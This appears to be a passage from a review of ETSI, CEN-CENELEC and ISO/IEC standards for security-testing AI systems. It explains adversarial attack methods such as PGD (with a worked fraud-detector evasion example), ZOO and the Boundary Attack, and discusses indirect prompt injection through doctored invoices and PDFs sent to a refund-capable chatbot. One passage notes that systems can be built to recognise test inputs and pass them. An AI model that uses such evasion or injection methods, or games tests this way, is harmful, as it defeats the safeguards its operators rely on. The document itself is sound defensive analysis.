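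## ETSI's report on security test methods for machine-learning models

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) describes how to calculate attacks, mostly on image classifiers, whereas OWASP's guides list risks and prompts for testers to try. Its 32 pages cover ways to generate test inputs, decide when to stop testing and judge whether the model passed. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, but it contains a few "should" sentences, so it can reach "recommended" on the four-step scale.

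The report covers individual machine-learning components. ETSI notes that testers also need to check how a component works with the rest of the system, but the report doesn't cover how to do this. In the retailer's case, it leaves out the file filter, the payment system and the chatbot's permissions. A tester could apply every method in the report to the language model without finding out that the chatbot can issue a refund of 5,000 euros.

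### Fuzzing and metamorphic testing

Some of the methods, such as fuzzing, come from ordinary software testing. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs to see what breaks. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the tool keeps any altered input that makes the program do something new, then alters that input further. For ordinary software, "new" means running code that no earlier input reached. A neural network runs almost the same code for every input, so the tool needs another measure. It can compare the network's internal activity with the activity from earlier inputs, and count an input as new if its activity differs enough from the closest earlier example.

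Metamorphic testing helps when nobody knows the correct output but the tester knows how two outputs should relate. ETSI uses the sine function as an example. Since sin(x) = sin(x + 2π), a program that returns different values for the two inputs has a bug, whatever the true value is. Similarly, a fraud detector should give the same score to two payments that differ only in a randomly assigned transaction number.

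Finding valid relations is harder than it looks. *AI Testing; Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), a broader report on testing that ETSI published seven months later as TR 103 910, includes an example in which flipping the image of a handwritten digit horizontally or vertically is assumed not to change the digit. But a 6 flipped both ways looks like a 9, so a model that correctly reads the flipped image as a 9 would fail the test.

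### Attacks sorted by the tester's knowledge

TR 104 066 lists 20 techniques for generating adversarial examples. Twelve require full knowledge of the model (white-box) and eight require none (black-box). Most white-box techniques use the gradient, which shows how the model's error changes as each input value changes. Black-box testers can estimate the gradient from the model's answers, search for an input that fools the model, or train a substitute model and attack that.

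| Technique | Knowledge | How it finds an attack | ETSI's rating of query efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Gradient Sign Method | Full | Takes one large step along the gradient's signs | High |
| Projected gradient descent | Full | Takes many small steps within a fixed limit | High |
| Carlini/Wagner | Full | Looks for the smallest change that works | Low |
| ZOO | None | Estimates the gradient from pairs of queries | Medium |
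| Boundary Attack | None | Starts with a large change that works and shrinks it | Low |
| Square Attack | None | Makes random changes to square patches of an image | Low |
| GenAttack | None | Breeds better candidates with a genetic algorithm | Low |

The report's division of techniques into black-box and white-box is not fully reliable. It lists universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that fool a model on almost any input, as a black-box technique. But the algorithm it describes relies on DeepFool, which it classes as white-box, so a tester would need access to the model's internals.

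### Projected gradient descent with small numbers

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly changes an input in the direction that increases the model's error. Apart from the notation, ETSI gives this formula:

x₀ = x, and then xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)) )

- x is the original input and y is its correct label.
- J is the loss, a number that grows as the model becomes more wrong about y.
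- ∇J is the gradient of the loss, with one entry for each input value. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative.
- α is the size of each step.
- The clip function pulls back any value that has moved more than ε (epsilon) from the original.

Epsilon is the perturbation budget. Here it limits the largest change to any single value (the L∞ norm). Other attacks limit the number of values changed (L0) or the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs (L2). Strictly speaking, the formula describes the basic iterative method, which is called PGD when it starts from a slightly noisy copy of x. The example below leaves out the noise.

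Suppose a toy fraud detector uses two features, the amount a and the time t since the card's last payment, both scaled from 0 to 1. It calculates a score s = 4a − 2t − 1 and converts it into a probability of fraud, 1/(1 + e^−s). It blocks a payment if the probability is at least 50%. A fraudulent payment with a = 0.60 and t = 0.30 has a score of 0.8 and a probability of 69%, so the detector blocks it.

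The loss for a payment that really is fraudulent is −ln(p), where p is the probability of fraud. Its gradient is −(1 − p) times the weights 4 and −2, or about (−1.24, 0.62). The signs are minus and plus, so the attack lowers the amount and lengthens the wait. With α = 0.10 and ε = 0.15, the first two steps look like this:

| | Amount | Time | Score | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payment | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 69% |
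| After step 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Step 2 before clipping | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.4 | 40% |
| Step 2 after clipping | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.1 | 48% |

The detector still blocks the payment after one step but lets it through after two. A tester who stopped after the first step would have reported that the detector resisted PGD at ε = 0.15, even though a second step at the same epsilon defeats it. Epsilon limits how far the payment may move, but it doesn't limit how many steps the tester takes.

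The step size matters too, since a first step of 0.15 would have succeeded. ETSI warns that PGD needs careful tuning and describes a version that adjusts the step size automatically. On real networks, the loss rises and falls irregularly, so extra steps and new starting points can find attacks that a short run misses.

The report includes one rule for the number of steps. One research team, using the basic iterative method on images, set the number to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. ETSI doesn't state the units, but the rule only makes sense if ε counts brightness levels, usually from 0 to 255. For a limit of eight levels, the rule gives ten steps. ETSI does not present it as a minimum for testers.

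A test also means little if it limits effort but not the size of the perturbation. The Carlini/Wagner attack has no upper limit on perturbation size and so, ETSI notes, always succeeds. A 100% success rate for this attack is therefore uninformative unless the tester also reports how large the perturbations were.

### The cost of queries

White-box testers compute the gradient on their own copy of the model, so each further step takes only computing time. Black-box attackers must send every trial input to a running system, whose owner can charge for queries, limit them or notice them. The number of queries is therefore a large part of the attacker budget.

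ZOO shows how quickly the number can grow. It estimates each entry of the gradient by moving one input value slightly up and down, and dividing the difference between the two outputs by the distance between the two inputs. Suppose the toy detector reveals its score. Amounts of 0.61 and 0.59 return scores of 0.84 and 0.76, and 0.08 divided by 0.02 gives 4, the weight of the amount. The estimate takes two queries per input value:

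| Input | Values | Queries for one full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Toy payment | 2 | 4 |
| Greyscale image, 28 × 28 pixels | 784 | 1,568 |
| Colour image, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 301,056 |

At ten steps, the colour image would need about three million queries. ZOO reduces this number by working on randomly chosen values and on a compressed version of the image. Another technique, SPSA, changes all the values at once, so each estimate takes two queries regardless of input size. However, its estimates are much noisier.

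The Boundary Attack needs only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a payment went through. It starts with an input that already fools the model and moves it closer to the original input as long as it still fools the model. The fraudster could start with a small payment that the bank accepts and raise the amount until the bank blocks it, but may lose a card each time a payment is blocked.

ETSI rates query efficiency only as low, medium or high, so a tester planning a black-box test can't learn from the ratings how many queries each technique typically needs. Some ratings also contradict the text. The report rates Square Attack's efficiency as low in the overview but describes it as "a technique with high query efficiency". It rates GenAttack below ZOO, although according to the text GenAttack can work with fewer queries.

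### Coverage and surprise

Software testers often use coverage, such as the share of the code their tests have run, to judge whether they have tested enough. ETSI describes several equivalents for neural networks. One is neuron coverage, the share of neurons (the network's basic computing units) whose output exceeds a threshold during testing. Suppose a network has four neurons. One test input pushes neurons 1 and 2 above the threshold, and another does the same for neurons 2 and 3. Coverage is then three out of four, or 75%.

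The formula in the report gives a different answer, 25%, because it counts only neurons that every test input activates, which here means neuron 2 alone. A tester who implemented the formula as written would get a useless number, since adding tests could never raise coverage and would often lower it. ETSI took the formula from the research paper that introduced the measure.

Other measures are based on how strongly each neuron responds. In k-multisection coverage, the tester divides the range of a neuron's outputs in training into k equal parts and counts how many parts the tests reach. If a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 2 in training, k is 4, and tests produce 0.2, 0.7 and 1.8, they reach three of the four parts. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range, such as 2.3.

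Surprise adequacy measures how much a test input differs from the training data, based on the activity of the model's neurons. The distance-based version divides the distance from the new input to the nearest training example of the same class by the distance from that example to the nearest one of another class. For example, distances of 3 and 2 give a surprise of 1.5. A high value suggests that the input is unlike the training data and that the model may be unreliable on it.

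All these measures describe which parts of the network the tests have exercised, but that is a poor guide to whether an attacker could fool it. ETSI cites a 2019 study by Dong and colleagues, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, and concludes that testers should not rely on coverage alone. In TR 103 910, ETSI adds that Dong and colleagues did not examine some of the more complex measures, such as coverage of combinations of features. Those may work better, but the study provides no evidence that they do.

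### Stopping when the model is robust enough

As an alternative to coverage, ETSI suggests setting a robustness goal before testing and stopping when the model meets it. One measure of robustness is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. For a fully connected layer, the tester adds up the absolute values of the weights leading into each neuron and takes the largest sum. The toy detector has only one neuron, so its constant is 4 + 2 = 6.

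The fraudulent payment's score was 0.8 above the threshold. Changing each feature by at most ε can lower the score by at most 6ε, so changes smaller than 0.8/6, or about 0.133, per feature cannot get the payment through. At ε = 0.10, therefore, no attacker can get this payment past the detector. This is local robustness because it holds for one payment, while global robustness would have to hold for every possible input.

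A proof like this is the best answer to the complaint that ETSI sets no attacker budget, because if nobody can succeed within the limit, it doesn't matter how many attempts the tester made. Such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks, and ETSI acknowledges that the calculations can be infeasible. A common shortcut is to multiply the constants of the layers. Three layers with a constant of 6 each give 216, which would reduce the guaranteed margin in the example from 0.133 to less than 0.004.

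The CLEVER score avoids this by estimating the smallest harmful change from samples, but the estimate can be wrong. Testers can also attack the model and record the smallest change that worked. That result again depends on their effort, because a weak attack finds only large changes and makes the model look more robust than it is.

Even a proof covers only attackers who keep their changes within ε. That is a sensible assumption when an attacker wants to alter a photograph unnoticed. But a fraudster can halve the amount of a payment, which would lower the toy payment's fraud probability to 40% and get it through.

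### Deciding whether a test has passed

A test oracle is a mechanism for deciding whether a model passed a test. For adversarial examples, the oracle is usually simple. ETSI defines a perturbation as a "semantically meaningless modification", so the correct label stays the same and any other answer is a failure.

In other cases the tester needs a substitute. A metamorphic relation or a second system that does the same job can serve as an oracle. If the two systems disagree, at least one is wrong, but they may share a fault and agree on the wrong answer. Statistical oracles give a probability that the test passed. The simplest oracle checks for "not a number", the value a program returns when a calculation has no defined result.

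All these oracles assume that the model behaves in the test as it does in normal use. ETSI therefore warns that developers must not design a system to recognise a test's adversarial examples and bypass normal operation to pass. A developer can unintentionally get a similar result by training the model on a public collection of test inputs. Testers can guard against both problems by generating new attacks for each test.

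However, ETSI also gives a reason to reuse old adversarial examples. They often transfer, meaning that an input made for one model also fools another. Reusing them therefore saves effort, and ETSI considers building a database of them justifiable. Such a database is useful for a quick first check, but the contest analysed by Dziemian and colleagues showed that attacks developed on a weak model can all fail against a stronger one that is still vulnerable.

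### Adaptation, effort and people

TR 104 066 only touches on adaptive attacks. ETSI explains that researchers developed the Carlini/Wagner attack to show that a defence called defensive distillation was ineffective, but it does not advise testers to develop attacks against the specific defences they are testing. It cites Carlini, Athalye and colleagues' guidelines for evaluating defences, but only for the point that SPSA has many settings to tune. Adaptation therefore ranks as "mentioned".

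Attacker effort is also rated "mentioned" because the report compares the efficiency of attacks and describes stop criteria but does not set a number of queries, steps or hours. A developer could use the criteria to choose a robustness goal, but ETSI does not recommend a value for that either.

The report does not mention human testers. People appear only as observers who might notice that someone has altered an image. The omission is understandable for PGD, because nobody can work out thousands of pixel changes by hand. But the report also leaves out manual changes, which MITRE has linked to real incidents.

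### What carries over to language models

The newest of the report's 43 references dates from 2021, and none is about jailbreaks or prompt injection, although ChatGPT had been public for a year and a half when the report appeared. Part of the explanation may be that the text was written earlier than its publication date suggests. The committee first met in December 2023 and expected to take over projects from an earlier ETSI group, according to *Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI (Securing Artificial Intelligence)*, a set of slides by its chair, Cadzow (2024).

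Some of the ideas still work for chatbots. GenAttack keeps the candidates that score best and combines them into new ones, much as the search attack by Nasr and colleagues improves its prompts. Metamorphic testing could give the retailer a good oracle for indirect prompt injection. The tester uploads an invoice with hidden instructions and the same invoice without them, and checks whether the chatbot takes the same actions both times. The tester should compare the refunds and messages sent rather than the wording of the chatbot's answers, which may vary between runs.

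PGD is harder to apply to text, because it makes small numerical changes to the input and words can't be changed that way. Gradients can still suggest which words or characters to swap, which is one way to produce the meaningless-looking strings in OWASP's scenarios. But this requires access to the model's internals, which a retailer that rents a model from another company usually doesn't have. Neuron coverage and surprise adequacy require the same access, so such a retailer usually can't use them either.

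Most attacks on chatbots have no useful counterpart to ε. An attacker who wants instructions for forging a receipt can write a prompt of any length, and it doesn't have to resemble an innocent one. With no limit on the change, a proof of robustness within ε doesn't help, and the attacker's effort is the main thing left for a test to specify. Effort therefore matters most in tests of chatbots, where TR 104 066 gives the least help in specifying it.

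ETSI still lists the July 2024 version of the report as the current edition. The newer documents shown on the committee's page, *TC SAI*, cover other subjects. One of them, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI*, is a report from January 2026.

### The broader testing report

TR 103 910 comes from a different ETSI committee, which specialises in testing methods. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, says in *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems* that it developed the report with the University of Göttingen and Germany's Federal Network Agency. The report covers correctness and bias as well as security, and refers readers to TR 104 066 for details of adversarial attacks.

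The report's main advantage is that it goes beyond single components, listing tests of the data, the training process, the assembled system and the system in operation. A retailer that followed this list would at least test the chatbot together with its filter and payment system. The report also recommends limiting the number of queries per user. Testers could use that limit as a realistic starting point for an attacker budget, although ETSI doesn't make that connection.

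ETSI writes that manual testing is "not sufficient" for a comprehensive check of a deep neural network and calls for a high degree of automation, though one annex suggests manually trying malformed or unexpected inputs. Both recommendations are reasonable, but neither covers when a developer should bring in skilled attackers.

Some of the advice suits ordinary errors better than attacks. ETSI points out that a single unexpected result does not necessarily mean a machine-learning system has failed, and recommends measuring how often such results occur. This is appropriate for a model that occasionally misreads a blurred photograph, but an attacker can repeat a prompt that rarely works, so even a rare success can be a serious security failure.

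The two reports also differ on known attacks. TR 103 910 suggests feeding a system known adversarial examples and checking whether it can identify and reject them, while TR 104 066 warns about systems that have memorised such examples. A detector that rejects them may be a legitimate defence, but the test can't distinguish it from a system that has memorised them. To tell the two apart, testers would need attacks made after the developer had finished the detector.

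## ETSI's baseline security requirements and implementation guide

ETSI's reports on test methods only give advice. Its requirements are in EN 304 223, the European Standard on baseline security for AI models and systems that it published in December 2025. The standard has 72 numbered provisions under 13 principles. One principle, with six provisions, covers testing.

### From a British code to a European Standard

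Hall, in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, traces the text to a code of practice on AI cyber security from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The code drew on guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had written with its American counterpart, CISA. ETSI built on the code in its April 2025 technical specification, TS 104 223, and then put that specification through the approval procedure for European Standards from September to December. The British government now plans to update its code to match the resulting text, according to the news site Wired-Gov.

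ETSI's *A world first* (2026), an article in its magazine, reports that national standards bodies in more than 30 countries collected comments from industry, governments and universities. The comments changed very little about testing. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), known as TR 104 128, quotes the April wording of every provision. Five of the six testing provisions are the same in both versions. In the sixth, ETSI only added that the release is "to System Operators and/or End-users".

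The wide consultation is good evidence that many organisations can accept these requirements, but not that tests done this way find weaknesses. The standard's 25 references are mostly laws, standards, frameworks and guidance from companies and governments, and none is an experimental study of attacks.

ETSI cites the January 2024 edition of the NIST taxonomy, although the 2025 edition had been out for nine months when ETSI published the standard. A developer who follows the reference will therefore miss the 2025 edition's numbered index of attacks and its sections on agents and on the difficulty of evaluating defences. ETSI cites the taxonomy only under the principle on threats and risks. The references for the testing principle include OWASP's AI Exchange and an Nvidia software toolkit for building guardrails, but not ETSI's own report on security test methods.

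### Thirteen principles and the companies they address

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Development | 5. Track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected |
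| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models safely |

ETSI addresses most provisions to three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, System Operators deploy it, and Data Custodians control the data it uses. One company can belong to several groups. A retailer that builds a chatbot on another company's language model is both a Developer and a System Operator, and the company that trained the model is also a Developer. The requirements don't cover researchers whose systems will never be deployed.

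End-users, such as the retailer's customers, mostly benefit from the provisions. But provision 5.2.1-4 includes them among those who "shall" protect sensitive data. This would be hard for a retailer to enforce or an assessor to check.

### The testing provisions, word by word

Several provisions outside the testing principle also affect how a developer tests:

| Provision | Addressed to | Verb | Content |
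|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers | shall | Test everything they release, within a security assessment |
| 5.2.5-2 | System Operators | shall | Test before deployment, with the Developers' support |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Both | should | Use independent testers with relevant skills for security testing |
| 5.1.2-2 | Both | shall | Design and build systems that withstand adversarial attacks |
| 5.1.3-1 | Both | shall | Analyse threats and manage risks |
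| 5.1.3-1, continued | Both | should | Include AI-specific attacks in the threat model |
| 5.2.3-3 | Both | shall | Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use |
| 5.4.1-2 | Developers | should | Test again after major updates |

None of the 72 provisions mentions red teaming, adaptive attacks or an amount of testing, so adaptation and attacker effort both rank as "not mentioned" on the four-step scale. Human testers rank as "recommended", because the independent testers in 5.2.5-2.1 are presumably people. ETSI does not define "independent", so a company might argue that colleagues from another department qualify.

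Under 5.2.5-1, Developers must ensure that a released system has been "tested as part of a security assessment process". ETSI doesn't define that process or mention attacks on the model. A Developer could scan a chatbot's web server for outdated software and argue that this was the test. The wording of 5.2.5-2 is even looser because it omits the word "security", so a retailer that checks before launch whether its chatbot finds the right orders has arguably done some testing.

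The provisions can sensibly be read together as requiring some adversarial testing. A developer has to analyse the threats and build a system that withstands adversarial attacks, and would struggle to show this without ever attacking the model. A strict assessor could insist on this reading, but it sets no minimum for the testing, so one afternoon of trying old jailbreaks would count.

The requirement to withstand attacks, 5.1.2-2, has the strongest wording of the group and is also the hardest to check. No language model withstands every attack, and ETSI acknowledges in 5.1.3-4 that AI systems keep a higher level of risk whatever controls a company applies. The provision also covers systems "designed and implemented to withstand" attacks, so one assessor might accept a design document that describes an input filter, while another might ask for the results of attacks on the filter. Hall writes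 that the standard turns security principles into "clear, testable requirements". That is true of the requirement to test, since an assessor can ask for a record, but hardly true of the requirement to withstand attacks, which an assessor can test only after choosing an attacker budget.

In provision 5.1.3-1, ETSI gives three examples of attacks for a threat model: data poisoning, model inversion (working out sensitive facts about the training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in that data). These suit the fraud detector better than the chatbot. ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection in the standard's introduction but not in any of its provisions.

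The nearest provision, 5.2.5-4.1, recommends that Developers check whether a model's outputs give System Operators or End-users "unintended influence over the system". This covers a customer who talks the chatbot into a 5,000-euro refund, but not the dishonest seller with the doctored invoice, because the seller is neither an operator nor a user of the chatbot.

Under 5.2.3-3, the retailer has to run evaluations itself instead of relying on the model supplier's test results. This is one of the more useful requirements in the standard. However, its term "re-run" suggests repeating existing evaluations, so a public benchmark with fixed attacks would probably satisfy the requirement. CAISI's experiment showed how much such attacks can miss. The retailer may also lack the details needed to repeat the supplier's tests, since ETSI only recommends that Developers share their findings.

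Provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires a company to carry out threat modelling for any security risks that arise when it adds or changes a setting, but 5.4.1-2 only recommends new security tests when it makes a major update to the whole system. ETSI does not define "major", so a developer could argue that a new version of the language model behind a chatbot is a minor update because nothing else has changed, although new versions can respond quite differently to the same attack.

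A provision on communication may discourage thorough testing. If a company identifies a threat that the Developers can't resolve, provision 5.1.3-2 requires the Developers to notify the System Operators, who must then inform End-users. This is fair to customers, but it means that a retailer may have to warn everyone who uses its chatbot if its testers find a way to hijack it, and has no such duty if they stop after ten attempts and find nothing. Requiring a minimum amount of testing would have reduced the incentive to stop early.

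ETSI has a reasonable excuse for leaving out numbers, because the standard is a baseline for every kind of organisation and the guide is meant for charities and local authorities as well as large companies. Forty hours of specialist testing might be too much for a charity with a simple chatbot and far too little for a company that trains models. But ETSI could have required each developer to record the attacks, the number of attempts and who carried them out. This would have taken the charity a few minutes and shown buyers how much testing supported a claim of conformity.

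### Four example systems in the guide

ETSI published the guide, TR 104 128, in May 2025, a month after the specification. For each provision it describes the risk and then gives example measures for four kinds of system:

- *Chatbot:* an organisation builds a chatbot on another company's language model. One of ETSI's variants is a small retailer whose chatbot recommends products and tracks orders.
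- *Fraud detection:* a mid-size software company takes an openly available classifier and trains it further to spot fraudulent transactions.
- *Language-model platform:* a technology company develops a model that handles text, audio and images, and sells access to it.
- *Open model:* a small organisation develops a language model, for example for legal work, and lets anyone download it.

Clause 6.9 covers testing. Its main suggestions are:

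| System | What to test | Penetration tests and red teaming | Outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | The risks on OWASP's language-model list, especially instructions hidden in uploaded PDFs | Add such attacks to the annual penetration test | Accredited penetration testers |
| Fraud detection | Evasion attacks from the threat model, plus ordinary software weaknesses | Include adversarial examples in the penetration test | The same, with relevant items from OWASP's AI Exchange |
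| Platform | Jailbreaks, memorised data, bias and attempts to extract information | Red-team exercises by people from several disciplines | Reputable red teamers |
| Open model | The same as for the platform, with a public summary | Light internal red teaming, with help from the open-source community | Volunteers, and paid experts if affordable |

The guide's suggestion is far more concrete than the standard. The PDF attack on the chatbot is nearly the same as the doctored invoice attack, so a retailer that followed the suggestion would at least test its system with a doctored invoice.

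But red teaming and outside experts appear here only as examples. ETSI describes the examples as "not exhaustive or limitative" and says that other solutions can also meet the provisions. Even sentences worded as instructions, such as "Use periodic penetration testing", are listed under "Example Measures/Controls", so red teaming ranks as "mentioned" on the four-step scale. The advice to use independent testers carries more weight because it is also in the standard. ETSI expects companies to follow such recommendations unless they are inappropriate, for instance because of the type of model, but it does not require companies to record why they decided against one.

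ETSI suggests penetration tests for the two applications and reserves red teaming for the models. This division is questionable for chatbots that can take actions such as approving refunds, because the target in CAISI's experiment was an agent with tools, and tailoring the attacks to it made a large difference. A good penetration tester adapts to the target anyway, so the label may matter little. The testers' knowledge of language models is more important. ETSI refers readers to CHECK, an NCSC scheme for penetration testing, but accreditation for testing ordinary computer systems does not show that a tester can write a good prompt injection.

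ETSI suggests that chatbot developers automatically test resistance to "common" attack patterns from the OWASP list before deployment, each time they change the software. This takes little effort and can reveal that an update has reopened an old weakness. If developers ran no other tests, it would be as weak as any other fixed list of attacks.

Testers need to adapt their attacks when a model's defences change. For the fraud detector, ETSI suggests replacing exact fraud scores with broad risk levels, so that outsiders learn less about how it decides. This would hamper ZOO, which estimates a model's gradient from small differences between scores, but it would not stop the Boundary Attack, which needs only to know whether a payment went through. A tester who used only ZOO before and after the change would miss this and conclude that the detector had become much more secure.

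The guide's advice on adversarial tests comes close to adaptive testing, but only the developer adapts. It advises developers to simulate prompt injections against the chatbot and then adjust its prompt templates and input checks, and to try fabricated transaction patterns on the fraud detector and then refine it. ETSI does not suggest testing the repaired system with new attacks designed to get around the repair. Tramèr and colleagues used attacks of that kind to break thirteen published defences.

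ETSI also gives an example of a useful test result. The developers of the fraud detector tell its operator that the detector rejects fewer evasion attacks when the payment goes to a vendor the cardholder has used before. The operator can then add a check for those payments. An overall success rate would have hidden this weakness, and a test with a few dozen payments might not have included enough familiar vendors to reveal it.

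The suggested effort depends more on what the developer can afford than on what an attacker can do. The small open-model developer gets the lightest programme, consisting of some internal red teaming, community volunteers and paid experts "if resources allow". But anyone can download this model, study its internals and attack it as often as they like without the developer noticing, whereas the company behind the platform can limit queries and ban suspicious customers.

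Volunteers are also an uncertain substitute for paid testers. One exceptional participant made a large difference in the contest analysed by Dziemian and colleagues, and a developer who depends on goodwill can't count on finding such a person. ETSI is realistic about money, but a buyer shouldn't assume that volunteer testing is equivalent to the platform's.

The clause does not specify how many attempts, hours or testers an attack should involve, or what success rate would be acceptable. The closest it comes is the annual penetration test. Elsewhere in the guide, ETSI explains that "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. If a chatbot's supplier changes the underlying model every few months, a yearly test would leave several versions untested by specialists.

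The guide also handles misuse awkwardly. ETSI puts the misuse of AI systems outside its scope, although it expects some of the security measures to reduce misuse as well. The guide still suggests testing the platform for jailbreaks and the open model for toxic content. For the chatbot, it relies on the OWASP list, which counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A retailer could therefore follow the chatbot example quite closely by testing thoroughly for doctored PDFs, without checking whether the chatbot would explain how to forge a receipt.

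ETSI's further reading on red teaming includes a critical review, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* The guide does not explain how to tell a serious exercise from a token one, so developers who want to know have to consult the review.

### Evidence for an assessor

Neither the standard nor the guide specifies what evidence of testing an assessor should accept. The guide's scope excludes verifying conformity, and the standard refers readers to a separate specification, TS 104 216, for conformance assessment. The standard describes that specification as if it were already available, but Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that it was still in development.

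A one-line log entry and a long specialist report could both serve as evidence that a developer tested a chatbot before release. TS 104 216 could settle much of what the standard leaves open if it requires assessors to record the attacks, the attempts and the testers' access. If it only requires them to check that a test report exists, it will confirm the weakest reading of 5.2.5-1.

ETSI has published a related specification, TS 104 008, on continuous auditing. In its announcement of 27 January, ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient because AI systems change through updates, retraining and new data. Under the specification, a company turns broad requirements into measurable quantities, collects evidence automatically and looks for failures in real time. The method covers quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security.

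For the retailer, this could mean uploading the same hundred doctored invoices to a test copy of the chatbot every night. A sudden rise in successful attacks would show within a day that an update had weakened the system. Nightly testing would also make up for the looseness of ETSI's rule on retesting, because nobody would have to decide whether an update was major. But the same hundred invoices would reveal little about new kinds of attack, so the company would have to keep adding new invoices or run an automated search that adapts to the chatbot.

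ETSI also planned a report on generative AI, TR 104 159, to accompany the standard. In its announcement of 14 January, ETSI (2026) called the report "upcoming" and promised "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary. A technical report can contain recommendations but not requirements. The report is due to cover deepfakes, misinformation and disinformation, confidentiality and copyright. Apart from confidentiality, these subjects mostly concern how people use generated content, so the report may add little about attacks on a chatbot.

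### The AI Act and the draft European cybersecurity standard

EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act. Under such a presumption, authorities treat a company that meets a standard as meeting the corresponding parts of the law. It applies only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. The Estonian standards body's entry for EN 304 223 lists "None" under directives or regulations. In its magazine, ETSI describes the standard as "positioned to support" the Act's cybersecurity provisions and writes that another committee, JTC 21, is developing the standards that will underpin the Act. A company can still use EN 304 223 to organise its security work, but it would have to show separately that it complies with the Act.

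JTC 21 belongs to CEN and CENELEC, the other two European standards organisations. Its draft on this subject is *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282, May 2026). The committee prepared it at the European Commission's request to support Article 15(5) of the Act, which covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Companies can also apply it to other systems, probably including the retailer's chatbot.

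The draft gives testing much more prominence than EN 304 223 does. A whole clause covers "verification and testing requirements", with separate parts on adversarial testing, resistance to poisoning, confidentiality, red-team testing, acceptance criteria and the lifecycle events that trigger a test. The part on adversarial testing is divided into general requirements, the choice of relevant attacks, test design and execution, and assumptions about what the attacker knows.

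Developers would therefore have to address red teaming and the attacker's knowledge, both of which ETSI left out of its provisions. Attacker effort has no heading of its own, though it could come under test design or acceptance criteria. Adversarial testing takes up only about a page, and the parts on red-team testing and acceptance criteria fit on a single page with parts of other clauses. That is too little space for detailed attacker budgets for different kinds of system, but one sentence would be enough to require developers to state the budget they used.

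The definitions could also narrow the tests. CEN-CENELEC defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" and adds that adversarial attacks rely on such examples. This fits an altered photograph but not a jailbreak. The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately and has a short part on threats to generative AI, but none of the headings in the testing clause refers to prompt injection or generative AI. Unless the text under those headings makes the connection, a developer could test a model thoroughly against small perturbations and address prompt injection only in its design.

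If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the introduction also allows a provider to use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility makes sense while testing tools are immature, and the written justification gives an assessor something to examine, which ETSI's recommendation on independent testers does not.

DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the German edition of the draft, was open to public comment until 15 July. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's text gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date and marks the document "Not Harmonized", so the text does not provide a presumption of conformity either. It can do so only after the EU cites the finished standard in the Official Journal.

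## ISO/IEC standards on testing AI systems and the red-teaming draft

ISO and IEC have built their approach to testing AI on software testing practices that predate language models. Their ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series, which they publish with the engineering association IEEE, covers how to plan, run and document tests of any software. *Overview of testing AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025), a technical specification published in November 2025 as TS 42119-2, applies the series to AI. A companion part on red teaming is in preparation.

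ISO/IEC charge 159 Swiss francs for the 34-page specification, but the contents list, the 46 definitions and the main text up to page 14 are free to read. Only the paid text includes the clauses on specialist tests for data and models, the coverage measures and an example risk assessment.

### The software testing series

The first four parts of the 29119 series cover concepts, processes, documents and test design techniques. The process part has three levels. A retailer testing a chatbot, for example, would set its general testing rules at the organisational level. A test manager would plan and monitor the chatbot's tests at the management level, and testers would design and run them at the dynamic level.

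The tests can be manual or automated, and scripted or unscripted. In unscripted testing, a tester can choose each input after seeing how the system handled the last one, much as an attacker would. The series therefore allows adaptive attacks, but testing from a fixed script also complies.

A test design technique is a procedure for deriving test cases. In equivalence partitioning, for example, the tester divides the possible inputs into groups and tries at least one input from each. The system should treat all inputs within a group the same way. For the chatbot's refund limit, the groups could be amounts up to 50 euros and amounts above that. Boundary value analysis adds cases at the edge, such as 50.00 and 50.01. Coverage is the share of groups or boundaries that the tests have reached.

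ISO/IEC first extended the series to AI in a technical report, TR 29119-11 (ISO/IEC, 2020). The report includes a clause called "Adversarial examples and testing", which starts on the same page as four other clauses. The main challenge the report discusses is the test oracle problem, which it describes as the difficulty of determining the expected result of a test. As a technical report, TR 29119-11 could not set requirements.

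### What the 2025 specification requires

The freely available part of TS 42119-2 contains three relevant "shall" requirements. Developers must test AI systems in accordance with the process part of the 29119 series, document the tests in accordance with its documentation part, and determine an appropriate treatment for risks that testing can address. The series' part on techniques is not a normative reference, so developers can choose which techniques to use.

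The choice of tests depends on risk, which ISO/IEC define as the probability of a negative event combined with its severity. A company lists the risks, estimates the likelihood and consequences of each, combines the two into an exposure level, and ranks the risks. It then decides how to treat them.

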